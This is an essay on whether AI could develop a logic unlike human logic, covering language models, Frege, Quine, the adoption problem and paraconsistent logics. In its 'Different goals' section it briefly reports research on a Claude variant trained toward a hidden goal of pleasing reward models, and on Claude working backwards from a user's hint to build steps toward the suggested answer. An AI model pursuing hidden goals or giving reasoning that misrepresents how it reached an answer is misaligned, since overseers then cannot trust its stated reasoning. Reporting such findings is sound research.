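# Whether artificial intelligence could develop a logic different from human logic

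## What it would mean for a machine to have a different logic

One common view is that a machine can only ever reason by the logic its designers put in, because people design computers and write their programs. Others expect that a machine that learns or redesigns itself could come to reason by a different logic, perhaps a universal one that humans only approximate. Who is right depends a good deal on what "a different logic" means, because the phrase can cover anything from an unfamiliar way of adding two numbers to a mind whose thoughts nobody could follow.

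### Logic, formal systems and proof

A logic is an account of which conclusions follow from which premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* begins with an argument about universities: if we charge high fees, only the rich will enrol; we do charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. Someone might dispute the first premise, but if both premises are true, so is the conclusion. This is roughly what logicians mean when they call an argument valid. The argument's form, "if A then B; A; therefore B", is traditionally called modus ponens.

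Excluded middle is the principle that for any statement, either it or its negation is true, so the last train either has left or has not. Non-contradiction is the principle that a statement and its negation are never both true, so a door cannot be both locked and not locked. Classical logic, the standard modern logic, accepts both principles and also holds that a contradiction implies every statement.

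Logicians have two ways of making "follows from" exact. They can call an argument valid if no interpretation of its words makes the premises true and the conclusion false, keeping the meanings of logical words such as "not" and "all" fixed. Or they can ask for a proof, a chain of small permitted steps from the premises to the conclusion. For classical first-order logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some", an argument passes one test exactly when it passes the other, as Stewart Shapiro and Teresa Kouri Kissel explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000).

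This sort of validity is a property of deductive arguments. A lot of everyday reasoning is inductive. For example, every observed swan was white and Smoothy is a swan, so Smoothy is white. The premises make the conclusion likely, but Smoothy may be black. Machines that learn from data generalise inductively, so two of them can reach different conclusions from the same examples without differing in their deductive logic.

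A formal system is a logic written down precisely enough for a machine to use. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Formal systems*, it consists of a precisely defined language, axioms, which are statements taken as starting points, and rules for deriving one statement from others. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier statements. Suppose the axioms are "A" and "if A then B", and the only rule is modus ponens. Then the three lines "A", "if A then B", "B" are a proof of B, and a program can check it by comparing the shapes of the lines, with no information about what A and B stand for. Proof assistants such as Lean, software in which people or programs write formal proofs, do this checking on a far larger scale. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if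 everything it proves is true.

### Programmed rules and learned dispositions

The widely used database program PostgreSQL has a programmed rule for the word "or". *Logical Operators*, a page from its manual, gives the rule in a table that includes a third truth value, null, which stands for "unknown". "Unknown or true" is true, and "unknown or false" is unknown. Somebody chose those entries, and anyone can look them up.

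A neural network, which has no such table, is a large mathematical function made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the numbers on the connections until the outputs fit the data. A language model is, in practice, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from what came before. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of the field, describes a second phase, fine-tuning, after that training. Reinforcement learning is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, for instance by rewarding a game-playing program when it wins.

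Nobody programmed modus ponens into a language model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that its model Claude learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". If Claude reasons in accordance with modus ponens, it does so because training left it with a disposition to produce that conclusion, usually, when given premises of that form. This disposition can be strong for familiar subjects and weak for strange ones, whereas the database treats "or" the same way whatever the data are about.

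The reasoning habits a machine learns may also be closer to human practice than textbook logic is. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tested how well language models account for the way people learn rules with a logical structure, compared with symbolic models, whose designers supply the logical building blocks. The language models fitted the human results better. This finding covers only one kind of learning task, but it shows that "human logic" is ambiguous. The term can mean the logic people have written down or the way they actually draw conclusions, and a machine could depart from one while staying close to the other.

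### Three senses of "the machine's logic"

"The machine's logic" is ambiguous too. It can mean the circuits and code that run the machine, the formal system in which the machine is meant to prove things (most machines have none), or the pattern its inferences actually follow, meaning which conclusions it draws from which premises.

The logic of a computer's circuits, the logic of a formal system it uses and the inferences it makes in conversation can differ. For example, a language model might run on ordinary chips, whose circuits work with two values, and write mathematical proofs in Lean, which accepts only the steps that its rules allow. The same model might also be given an argument in plain English: "If you want to drive a car, you must have a driver's licence. You do not want to drive a car. So you need not have a licence." The conclusion doesn't follow, since some other rule might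 demand the licence. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes almost exactly this argument among its examples of models' errors, and on an item of a related form, GPT-4o, an old model by now, called the invalid inference valid. A model like that could run on chips that work correctly and write proofs that Lean accepts, but still break one of Lean's rules in conversation.

An error of this kind does not amount to a different logic. People make the same mistake, and nobody concludes that they have a different logic, partly because they tend to withdraw the step when someone points it out. To count as a different logic, a machine's departures from human logic would presumably have to be systematic, and the machine would have to keep to them when challenged and use them to correct its other conclusions. How systematic they would have to be is a hard question, and a list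 of wrong answers won't settle it.

One can record which conclusions a language model draws from which premises, even if one doubts that it really infers anything. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model's "inference" is purely statistical. On this account, the model chooses the next word that best continues the text, and the result resembles reasoning because the training data contains patterns of human reasoning. This could be right about the mechanism, but one could still describe which conclusions the model draws, much as one can say that a pocket calculator adds without claiming that it understands numbers.

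### Five grades of difference

A machine's reasoning can differ from ours slightly or greatly. The smallest difference is a different procedure that reaches the same answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, and Anthropic illustrates the findings with the sum 36 + 59. One path through the network approximates the total while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give the correct answer, 95. When a user asks how it got there, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one. The researchers' tools capture only a fraction of the computation, so there may be more to the procedure than this.

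A machine may also have concepts that differ from ours. AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts that were new to human players from the program's internal representations and taught them to four grandmasters. This doesn't show that people can learn everything such a machine knows, because the method searched for teachable concepts and would have passed over any that people cannot learn. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many ordinary human chess concepts can also be recovered from the network, although it was trained without human games. These findings concern concepts rather than logic in the strict sense, since a grandmaster and AlphaZero may apply different concepts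 to a position and still agree about which moves are legal and what follows from each.

A machine could also reason from different axioms, or stronger ones. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one parallel to a line runs through any point outside it. Nineteenth-century mathematicians replaced this axiom with others and arrived at geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, this led many thinkers to give up the idea that axioms are evident truths and to see mathematics as working out what follows from axioms, whatever those axioms may be true of. A Euclidean and a non-Euclidean geometer can accept all of each other's inferences, since each grants that the other's theorems follow from the other's axioms.

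Axioms also differ in strength. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that formal systems containing a modest amount of arithmetic leave some statements neither provable nor refutable, and the theorem was later extended to every consistent system of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that some other system can always prove the missing statement, trivially, by taking it as an axiom. So a machine with more axioms than ours might prove things that we cannot while using only familiar steps of inference.

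Two reasoners with different relations of consequence can accept the same premises, in the same words, and disagree about whether a conclusion follows. The PostgreSQL tables give a small example. If A is null, then "not A" is also null, and because "null or null" is null, "A or not A" comes out unknown. Classical logic counts it true whatever A is. (The database runs on two-valued circuits and uses more than one bit to encode the three values.) Among the more thorough alternatives logicians have developed, intuitionistic logic does not allow the step from "it is not the case that not A" to A, and paraconsistent logics deny that a contradiction implies everything. Writing out each side's axioms does not help resolve these disagreements, because the sides disagree about what the axioms imply.

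The line between having different axioms and having a different relation of consequence is not sharp. Anyone who knows the words will accept the inference from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin". Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers would not call it deductively valid, because it depends on what "cousin" means and not on the form of the sentences. Which arguments are valid depends on which words one treats as logical, and Alfred Tarski, whose 1936 work underlies the modern definition of consequence, left open whether there is a principled way to choose them. Whether a strange machine has a different logic or only some extra assumptions can therefore depend on that choice.

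The largest difference would be reasoning so unlike ours that we could not recognise it as reasoning. Nobody can give an example, because anyone who described how its conclusions follow from its premises would already be recognising it as reasoning. Philosophers discuss a related case, the logical alien, an imagined thinker whose basic laws of inference contradict ours, though some doubt that the idea makes sense. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI describes AI as an alien mind, but it isn't clear from the phrase alone which of these differences he means.

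### Different goals

A machine can pursue strange goals using ordinary logic. Two equally skilled chess players, one trying to win and the other trying to let a child win, can calculate the same variations and agree on where each move leads, yet choose opposite moves. Anthropic describes a variant of Claude that researchers trained towards a hidden goal of satisfying the biases of reward models, the auxiliary systems that score a model's answers during training. Pursuing that goal does not require a new rule of inference.

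The two are harder to separate in observed behaviour. The same Anthropic report found that when a user supplies a hint about the answer to a hard mathematics problem, Claude sometimes works backwards, looking for intermediate steps that lead to the suggested result. A reader who saw only the written steps might conclude that Claude's logic is defective, when the cause is the hint. So anyone who claims that a machine has its own logic has to rule out that it was aiming at something other than the right answer.

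### Two simple answers

The claim that "a machine is bounded by its programming" is true, and nearly trivial, if a machine's logic means its circuits and code, since even a learned disposition operates only through code that somebody or something wrote. But people who make this claim usually mean something about the machine's inferences, and that requires a further argument. In the database, the programmers did fix the conclusions, table entry by table entry. A language model's code specifies how to combine the numbers in the network and how to adjust them during training, but it doesn't list the conclusions the model will draw afterwards. The claim is more defensible for a machine whose results count only when the proof checker Lean accepts them, because that machine has to follow Lean's rules as long as the checker stays in place.

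Training gives a machine a pattern of inference that nobody wrote down, and the claim that "a machine is free to find its own logic" relies on this. But an unwritten pattern can still be familiar, especially when the training data are human writing. Claude's addition uses a new procedure and AlphaZero's chess uses some new concepts, but "its own logic" suggests a new relation of consequence. Of the working machines described above, only the database has such a relation, and its programmers gave it its three-valued logic.

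## Whether anything could think against the basic laws of logic

A logical alien, a thinker whose basic laws of logic contradict ours, would be far stranger than a database with a third truth value. *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (Conant, 1991) traces the idea to René Descartes, who held in the seventeenth century that God could have made contradictions true. He thought humans cannot conceive of this only because God gave us minds of a certain kind. He also thought we can know it is possible without grasping it, just as we can touch a mountain but not put our arms round it.

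Without God, this account makes the laws of logic facts about how human minds work, and other minds might work differently. Gottlob Frege, the German logician who invented much of modern logic, attacked that view in 1893, and most later discussion starts from his criticism.

### Frege's thought experiment

Frege's opponents took the laws of logic to be generalisations about how people think, a position called psychologism. Frege complained that on this view, the law of identity (that every object is identical with itself) amounts to something like "people in 1893 find it impossible to accept that an object differs from itself". But the law isn't about people or a particular year. Everyone could also accept something false, so being true must be different from being generally accepted.

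In the introduction to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, Frege imagines beings whose laws of thought contradict ours and lead them to different results in practice. A psychologistic logician could only say that their laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege would say instead that we had found "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

His reason is that anyone who met such beings would want to know who was right. If the psychologistic logician accepts that as a fair question, he has given up psychologism, because he has accepted a standard of correctness that isn't a fact about any population's habits. If he rejects the question, he has trouble recommending his own theory. By his own account, when he calls the theory true he can only mean that creatures like him cannot help believing it, and the other beings may have no trouble disbelieving it.

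This is a good argument against psychologism, but it leaves unclear what is wrong with the aliens. *Do Logical Aliens Think?* (Kristoffer Willert, 2024) explains how Frege's commentators disagree about this. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker read Frege as holding that the aliens think, but very badly. Their reading fits Frege's claim that the laws of logic prescribe how one ought to think, since there is little point in prescribing what nobody could fail to do. But Frege also wrote that a person who does not acknowledge the basic laws abandons judgement altogether, which suggests that the aliens are not thinking at all.

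Someone who makes an ordinary slip in logic still seems to be thinking, just as a chess player who absent-mindedly moves a knight to the wrong square is still playing chess. It is therefore hard to believe that thinking requires every step to obey the laws of logic. Willert proposes an intermediate reading, on which a thinker has to acknowledge the basic laws and be sensitive to them but can still break them. On this reading, someone who contradicts herself and is embarrassed when a friend points it out is thinking, while a being that systematically rejected the law of non-contradiction and saw nothing to correct would not be. This seems the most sensible version of the claim, although it is vague about how much a being has to acknowledge to count as a thinker.

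### Conant's argument that there is nothing to deny

Suppose an alien produces a sentence that we want to report as "some objects are not identical with themselves". If we say that the alien disagrees with us, we mean that its claim and ours cannot both be true. That is a logical relation, and in asserting it we apply the law of non-contradiction to the alien's words. Without that law, we can say only that the alien makes different noises from ours, which doesn't amount to disagreement. So either the alien's thoughts conflict with ours and our logic applies to them, or they stand in no logical relation to ours and we have no reason to call them thoughts.

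Conant argues that we can't even say that logical aliens are impossible. On Frege's account of judgement, a person first grasps a thought and then decides whether it is true or false. To judge that "there could be illogical thought" is false, we would therefore have to grasp what it would be for it to be true. But the argument about disagreement was supposed to show that there is nothing there to grasp. If "there could be illogical thought" has no sense, then neither does "there could not be illogical thought", because adding "not" to nonsense does not give it sense. The argument then shows that we had not yet asked a question, rather than that thought has a limit.

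Conant finds this conclusion in the *Tractatus*, which Ludwig Wittgenstein ends by telling readers to treat its sentences as a ladder and throw it away after climbing it. Other interpreters think Wittgenstein wanted to convey a deep truth about logic that no sentence can express. Conant replies that this repeats the problem with Descartes's mountain, because it requires us to grasp a thought that we admit we cannot think.

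The American philosopher Hilary Putnam once argued that at least one law of logic could never be rationally given up, the law that not every statement is both true and false. He later came to think that nobody had made clear sense of the question of whether such a law could be revised.

Sofia Miguens's 2020 edited volume, *The Logical Alien*, collects replies to Conant. In a review of the book, *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, Nicola Spinelli describes Barry Stroud's chapter as the sceptical one. Stroud doubts that Conant has read Frege correctly, and he disputes the idea that necessary truths can be explained.

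Spinelli adds his own objection. Conant's last step assumes that to grasp a thought is to grasp what the world would be like if it were true and if it were false. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, did not accept this. He distinguished meaningless strings of words, such as "but or home", from absurd expressions, such as "round square", which have a meaning but could not describe anything. We understand "round square" well enough to explain why there are no round squares. If "logically alien thought" is absurd in the same way, we can understand the phrase and deny that there could be any such thought.

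This looks to me like a strong objection, and ordinary mathematics supports it.

To prove that no fraction multiplied by itself gives two, mathematicians suppose that one does and derive a contradiction. It would be odd to say that they have supposed nothing. Conant could answer that the proof still relies on the laws of logic, whereas anyone who supposes that those laws don't hold has no way to work out what follows. That answer is fair, but it applies only to a being that shares none of our laws. As Spinelli points out, classical and intuitionist logicians reject some of each other's laws, and neither side seriously believes that the other isn't thinking logically.

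### Quine on translation

The American philosopher W. V. Quine reached a related conclusion by asking how anyone could find out that a being reasons illogically. Some anthropologists, most famously Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, had described peoples who tolerate contradictions. Quine suspected bad translation. His argument, from *Word and Object* (1960) and *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), goes roughly as follows:

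1. A translator who starts from nothing can learn what foreign words mean only from what the speakers say and do, and above all from which sentences they accept and reject.
2. The translator picks out the word for "not" by finding one that turns sentences the speakers accept into sentences they reject. The word for "and" is the one that makes compounds they accept just when they accept both parts.
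3. If a translation has the speakers sincerely asserting something obviously false, the translation is more likely to be wrong than the speakers are to be that foolish.
4. Hardly anything is more obviously false than a plain contradiction.
5. So any evidence that the speakers accept "p and not p" is better evidence that the translator has the wrong word for "and" or "not".
6. The same goes for speakers of our own language. A logician who claims to deny a basic law has given "not" or "and" a new meaning, and so has changed the subject.

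People already interpret each other this way. If someone asks whether it is raining and a friend answers "it is and it isn't", the listener concludes that it is probably drizzling, not that the friend rejects non-contradiction.

Quine thought that changing the subject could be reasonable. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) he had argued that no statement is immune to revision, and he mentioned proposals to drop the law of excluded middle in order to simplify quantum mechanics. These positions are compatible, though in some tension, because we might have good reasons to replace a law of logic even if we would also be replacing the concepts in it.

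The third premise is advice on choosing between translations. It supports the conclusion that we would never have good grounds for describing a being as denying a basic law, but it does not directly show that no such being exists. Quine could reach that stronger conclusion by adding that there is no fact about what a speaker means beyond what good translations capture, but that is much more controversial than anything in the list.

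A different difficulty for the sixth step is that rival logicians do seem to disagree. A classical mathematician may prove that a number with some property exists by showing that a contradiction would result if there were no such number. An intuitionist can understand every line of the proof and still object that the last line does not follow from the others. Both learned "not" in the same way and agree about nearly every other use of it. If they merely meant different things by the word, they could settle the matter by agreeing to use two words, but they don't.

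In 1985 the logician Vann McGee challenged even modus ponens, using an example from the 1980 American presidential election. Before the election, the Republican Ronald Reagan led the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and another Republican, John Anderson, was far behind. McGee considered this argument: "If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. A Republican will win. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will." The premises look true, but the conclusion looks false, since Carter was the most likely winner if Reagan lost. Many logicians think the example fails, but it would be strange to conclude that McGee doesn't understand the word "if".

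Some philosophers hold that understanding a logical word is just being ready to make certain inferences with it. Viviane Fairbank and Ulf Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, note that this view makes it hard to see how anyone could change their mind about a basic principle without changing what they mean. Disputes between logicians then also become hard to treat as genuine. One solution is to judge whether speakers mean something different by how much usage they share. Someone who refuses one inference but uses "not" as we do almost everywhere else is probably disagreeing with us, whereas someone who shares none of our usage is probably talking about something else, if they are talking at all. Quine's argument then works well against a complete logical alien but poorly against an intuitionist.

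Even where meanings differ, there may still be something to argue about. Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometers may mean different things by "line", yet physicists can ask whose concepts fit physical space. Perhaps we could similarly ask which "not" is best for reasoning about the world. Paul Boghossian and Crispin Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, doubt that the comparison holds, because geometry has pure and applied forms and they can't see what the corresponding distinction in logic would be.

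### Carroll's regress and the case of Harry

Frege, Conant and Quine discussed beings that already reason differently from us. A separate puzzle, whether a reasoner could change its basic rules by accepting new ones, goes back to a short dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895.

In Carroll's dialogue the Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but does not yet accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and still does not accept Z. So Achilles asks it to grant (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise grants that too. This can go on for ever. Achilles keeps adding premises, but the Tortoise already had enough and does not draw the conclusion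 from them.

Quine used the regress against the idea that logic is true by convention. A convention about logic has to be general, because it covers infinitely many statements, and applying it to any particular statement takes an inference. So people would need logic before they could apply the conventions that were supposed to create it. According to Daniel Cohnitz and Carlo Nicolai, in *How to adopt a logic*, Saul Kripke thought this argument counted just as strongly against Quine's own view that logical laws are hypotheses like any others, because working out what follows from a hypothesis also takes logic.

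Kripke presented his argument in lectures in 1974. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, developed it about forty years later and named it the "adoption problem". In her example, a character named Harry does not see that a universal statement implies its instances, so he lacks the rule that logicians call universal instantiation. He is otherwise reasonable and takes our word for things. We tell him that all ravens are black, show him a closed box with a raven inside, and ask what colour the raven is. He doesn't know. We then tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He believes this too, but he still can't say what colour the raven is.

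Harry is stuck because the principle we gave him is itself a universal statement. To use it, he must get from "every universal statement implies each of its instances" to "the statement that all ravens are black implies each of its instances". That step is a case of universal instantiation, which he cannot do.

The adoption problem is the claim that certain basic rules cannot be adopted, because a person who already reasons by them has no need to adopt them and a person who doesn't is unable to. Here, "adopting" a rule means starting to reason by it because one has accepted a statement of it. A pill or a blow to the head might make someone start reasoning by a rule, but this wouldn't count as adopting it, because the change wouldn't result from accepting the statement.

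### Which rules the problem covers

The main cases are universal instantiation and modus ponens. A stated rule of inference normally has the form "whenever you have premises of this kind, you may draw a conclusion of that kind". To apply such a rule, you have to instantiate it to the case at hand, because it is general, and infer its "then" part once its "if" part holds, because it is conditional. Birman thinks the problem may extend to non-contradiction, identity and adjunction (the step from A and B separately to "A and B"). Fairbank and Hlobil report that the exact list is controversial.

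Many rules fall outside it. Cohnitz and Nicolai consider someone who can't infer "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". We can tell this person that if a particular thing has a property, then something has that property. They can apply this advice with abilities they already have, because doing so doesn't require the inference they lack.

The problem also applies only to taking up new rules, so it doesn't count against the many proposed changes to classical logic that drop old ones. For example, an intuitionist who recommends that we stop relying on excluded middle is not asking anyone to do what Harry can't.

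### Replies to the adoption problem

Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that the problem has little bearing on real changes of logic. To apply a new principle, Harry needs to be able to put a particular expression in the open place in a pattern and to reason with conditionals, but he doesn't need universal instantiation in full. They think anyone who speaks a language and can make basic inferences of any kind already has the two abilities he needs. On this view, some basic skills can't be adopted, but anyone in a position to consider a change of logic has them.

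Boghossian and Wright find two gaps in the original argument. First, it assumes that a person must already be able to apply a rule before hearing it, when hearing it might bring about the ability and its first use at the same time. Second, it assumes that following a rule means inferring from the rule what to do. That can't be right for every rule of inference, because each inference would then need another one before it and nobody could ever begin. A tennis player who decides to come to the net after her first serve and stay back after her second can do so without deducing what to do at every point. Perhaps Harry could follow the principle about universal statements in the same direct way.

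Boghossian and Wright then raise a problem that is harder to avoid. Harry has to understand the word "all" in the principle we give him. If his understanding of "all" does not already commit him to inferring instances from a general claim, he will understand the principle in the same limited way, and it will not lead him to any new inferences. If it does, he is noticing a commitment he already had rather than freely adopting a rule. This problem affects any logical word whose rules can't be stated without using that word or an equivalent. Depending on which words a language takes as basic, it could affect "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some".

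One might object that nobody could understand "all" even partly without being willing to apply it to instances. Boghossian and Wright admit that Harry's state of mind would be bizarre, but they think it is at least intelligible. He might look at a tray and correctly report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, without inferring anything from the report.

Michael Devitt and Jillian Rose Roberts, whose view Fairbank and Hlobil summarise, treat inference as a practical skill. Harry will not learn to infer by memorising a principle, just as people do not learn to ride a bicycle by memorising a description of cycling. He needs a coach who tells him what to infer, case by case, until he can do it alone. If his reasons for accepting the principle were good, the change in his habits could still count as rational. Defenders of the adoption problem can reply that this is not adoption in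 their sense, and that seems correct. But both sides then agree on the main point, that accepting the principle was not enough.

### Finn's core, and giving rules up

Suki Finn argues that the adoption problem limits which logics anyone could use. As Fairbank and Hlobil describe her argument, a logical principle that guides reasoning has to be a general conditional, so applying one requires modus ponens and universal instantiation. This is true even of those two principles themselves, so nobody can adopt either of them, though people can adopt all the others. On this account, a reasoner who follows the stated rules of any logic, however unusual, would already have both.

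One objection is that some logicians, including advocates of a system called the Logic of Paradox, reject modus ponens and seem to reason perfectly well. Finn could borrow a reply from Boghossian and Wright. Suppose McGee's example persuades someone to allow modus ponens only when the conclusion is not itself a conditional. Their new rule is that whenever the premises have the right form and the conclusion meets this condition, one may draw it. Applying that rule to every case it covers, without further exceptions, takes instantiation and detachment. A person can restrict either of these within a particular language, but must still use some version of it to apply the restriction.

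Giving up the rules completely is even harder. Suppose Harry has grown up, reasons normally and works on a scientific theory that keeps going wrong. He comes to believe that if he gives up modus ponens, the trouble will stop. To act on this belief, he has to apply it to his own situation and conclude that he should give up the rule, and he relies on modus ponens to draw that conclusion.

Harry's evidence would presumably be a false prediction that he derived from the theory. If he needed modus ponens to derive it, then distrusting modus ponens would also take away his reason for thinking there was a problem.

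Joshua Schechter objected to this in conversation with Boghossian and Wright. If a witness declares under oath that he is unreliable, we can conclude that he is unreliable without trusting him. Either he is reliable, in which case his statement is true and he is unreliable, or he isn't reliable to begin with. Schechter suggested treating a suspect rule of inference in the same way. Boghossian and Wright reply that a failed prediction never shows by itself which part of a theory is wrong. If the rule is sound, some other part of the theory is wrong, so assuming that the rule is sound doesn't lead to the conclusion that it isn't.

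### How much of logic this protects

Boghossian and Wright add that revising a theory rationally also requires some aversion to inconsistency, since otherwise a clash between theory and evidence would be no reason to change anything. Detachment, instantiation and this aversion form a small core. The aversion required may be as weak as Putnam's principle that not every statement is both true and false. The core does not include excluded middle, the step from "not not A" to A, or the principle that a contradiction implies everything. As far as these arguments go, a being could reject all three and still be a reasoner whom we could understand and argue with.

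Even the core has a limited reach, because the arguments of Finn and of Boghossian and Wright apply only to reasoners who state rules, follow them and revise them for reasons. In an ancient story, usually credited to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a dog loses its quarry where the road divides into three. It sniffs at two of the paths, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing. If the story is right, the dog is disposed to act as though it had ruled out two possibilities and inferred the third, though nobody gave it a rule and it couldn't have understood one. By contrast, Harry understands and believes a rule and can repeat it, but he still doesn't know what colour the raven is.

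## Logics other than the classical one, and machines built on them

Chrysippus's dog chose its road by a pattern that logicians call disjunctive syllogism: A or B; not A; therefore B. Some logicians reject this inference, safe as it looks, and have designed reasoning programs that do without it. Others reject excluded middle, or a law about how "and" combines with "or". Even the logic that people have written down is therefore not a single system, and they have been arguing about it for about a century.

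*Alternative Logics* (Pucella, 2007) describes the philosopher Susan Haack's distinction between extended and deviant logics. An extended logic adds vocabulary to classical logic, such as "necessarily" or "at some later time", while a deviant logic gives up some classical principle. Haack then asks when a deviant logic is a rival to classical logic and when it is a tool for a different job, which a classical logician might use too.

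### Intuitionistic logic and excluded middle

Classical mathematicians have a short proof that an irrational number (one that is not a ratio of whole numbers) raised to an irrational power can give a rational result. The number √2 raised to the power √2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives exactly 2, which provides an example instead.

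An intuitionist objects that the proof hasn't produced one. It gives two candidates and uses excluded middle to conclude that one of them works, but it doesn't establish which. A much harder theorem shows that the first number is irrational, so the second candidate is the right one. Intuitionists, beginning with the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, think that mathematics consists of constructions. For them, we may assert "A or B" only when we can establish A or establish B, so we may assert "A or not A" only when we can prove A or refute it. Nothing guarantees that we can always do one or the other.

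The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov offered a reading of this logic in 1931 that a classical logician can accept. As Bacciagaluppi (2013) explains in *Is logic empirical?*, each statement stands for solving a mathematical task. "Not A" stands for showing that A's task is impossible, since merely failing to solve a task is not itself a task. Excluded middle would then mean that for every task we can either solve it or show it to be impossible, and there is no reason to expect that.

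On this reading, intuitionistic logic describes only mathematical tasks, and classical logic still applies everywhere else. Many intuitionists instead think their logic governs all rigorous thought and that classical mathematicians have been making a mistake.

Computer scientists have had less need to settle the question. As Pucella notes, the proof assistants Coq and Nuprl are built on an intuitionistic logic because a constructive proof that something exists contains a method for finding it, which the software can extract as a working program.

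### Paraconsistent logic and Belnap's four values

Suppose a hospital's records list Mr Hill as allergic to penicillin on one page and as not allergic on another. From the first entry it follows that he is allergic or has diabetes, since "A or B" is true whenever A is. Given the second entry, that he is not allergic, it follows by disjunctive syllogism that he has diabetes. The same steps would prove that he doesn't have diabetes, or any other statement, so a contradiction implies everything in classical logic.

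To keep a computer from treating patients on this basis, a paraconsistent logic has to block one of the three steps. Some defenders of these logics believe that a few contradictions are true. The American logician Nuel Belnap gave a more practical reason for using such a logic in *How a computer should think* (1977). A computer that answers questions gets its information from many people, and sooner or later two of them will disagree. The computer often can't tell who is right, but it still has to answer questions about everything else.

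Belnap gave each statement one of four values, according to what the computer's sources have said. A statement is "told true" if at least one source has asserted it and none has denied it, and "told false" if at least one has denied it and none has asserted it. It is "told both" if some source has asserted it and some source has denied it, and "told neither" if nobody has said anything. Negation swaps "told true" with "told false" and leaves the other two as they are:

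| A | not A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| both | both |
| neither | neither |
| false | true |

For "A and B", find the value of A on the left and the value of B along the top:

| and | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **both** | both | both | false | false |
| **neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **false** | false | false | false | false |

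The odd entry, which makes "both and neither" false, makes more sense if we treat each value as the answers to two separate questions: do the reports support the statement, and do they count against it? The reports support "A and B" only if they support both A and B, and they count against it if they count against either part. Suppose the sources have both asserted and denied A, and have said nothing about B. The reports don't support "A and B", because nobody has asserted B, but they count against it, because somebody has denied A. So the value is "told false". The reports support "A or B" if they support either part, and count against it only if they count against both.

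An argument is valid in this logic if its conclusion is "told true" or "told both" whenever each of its premises has one of these values. *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, an entry in TPTP, a library of test problems for theorem provers, lists the same two values as acceptable.

Mr Hill's family doctor has recorded that he is allergic to penicillin and a ward nurse has recorded that he is not, so "Hill is allergic" is told both. By the table, "Hill is not allergic" and the contradiction "Hill is allergic and Hill is not allergic" are also told both. The doctor has also recorded that Hill is over sixty, which is told true. Nobody has mentioned diabetes, so "Hill has diabetes" is told neither. The database counts "Hill is allergic or he has diabetes" as told true, because the doctor's report supports the first half, and "Hill is not allergic" as at least told true. The argument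 for "Hill has diabetes" therefore has acceptable premises and an unacceptable conclusion. The database can still report Hill's age and flag the allergy as disputed without concluding that he has diabetes.

The blocked step is disjunctive syllogism, and blocking it is justified here because the only support for "Hill is allergic or he has diabetes" was the report that he is allergic. The nurse's denial casts doubt on that report, so it gives us less reason to believe the "or" statement and no reason to believe that he has diabetes. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic For Equivocators*, applies the same check to a case where B is plainly false and gets the same result.

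Belnap's logic has drawbacks, though. A computer that follows it cannot use disjunctive syllogism even when its records are consistent, so it could not reason like Chrysippus's dog. The logic also has no logical truths, because if nobody has said anything about A, then "A or not A" is told neither true nor false. The TPTP entry adds that the logic has no word for "if" and concludes, "Not very useful!" Belnap proposed only that people should sometimes use it.

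Four values may not be enough once computers report to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a hypothetical server that receives reports on the same statement from two computers. One marks the statement as told true, and the other marks it as told both true and false. None of the four values can record that combination.

Researchers have since built systems on Belnap's idea. According to *Relevance Logic in Computer Science*, some AI researchers borrowed the four values, while others used the proof rules of relevance logic, a family of logics in which premises must be relevant to the conclusion. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) connects a paraconsistent reasoning program to a language model as one of its sources. The program queries the model separately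 on whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. For example, the model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whose discovery counts.

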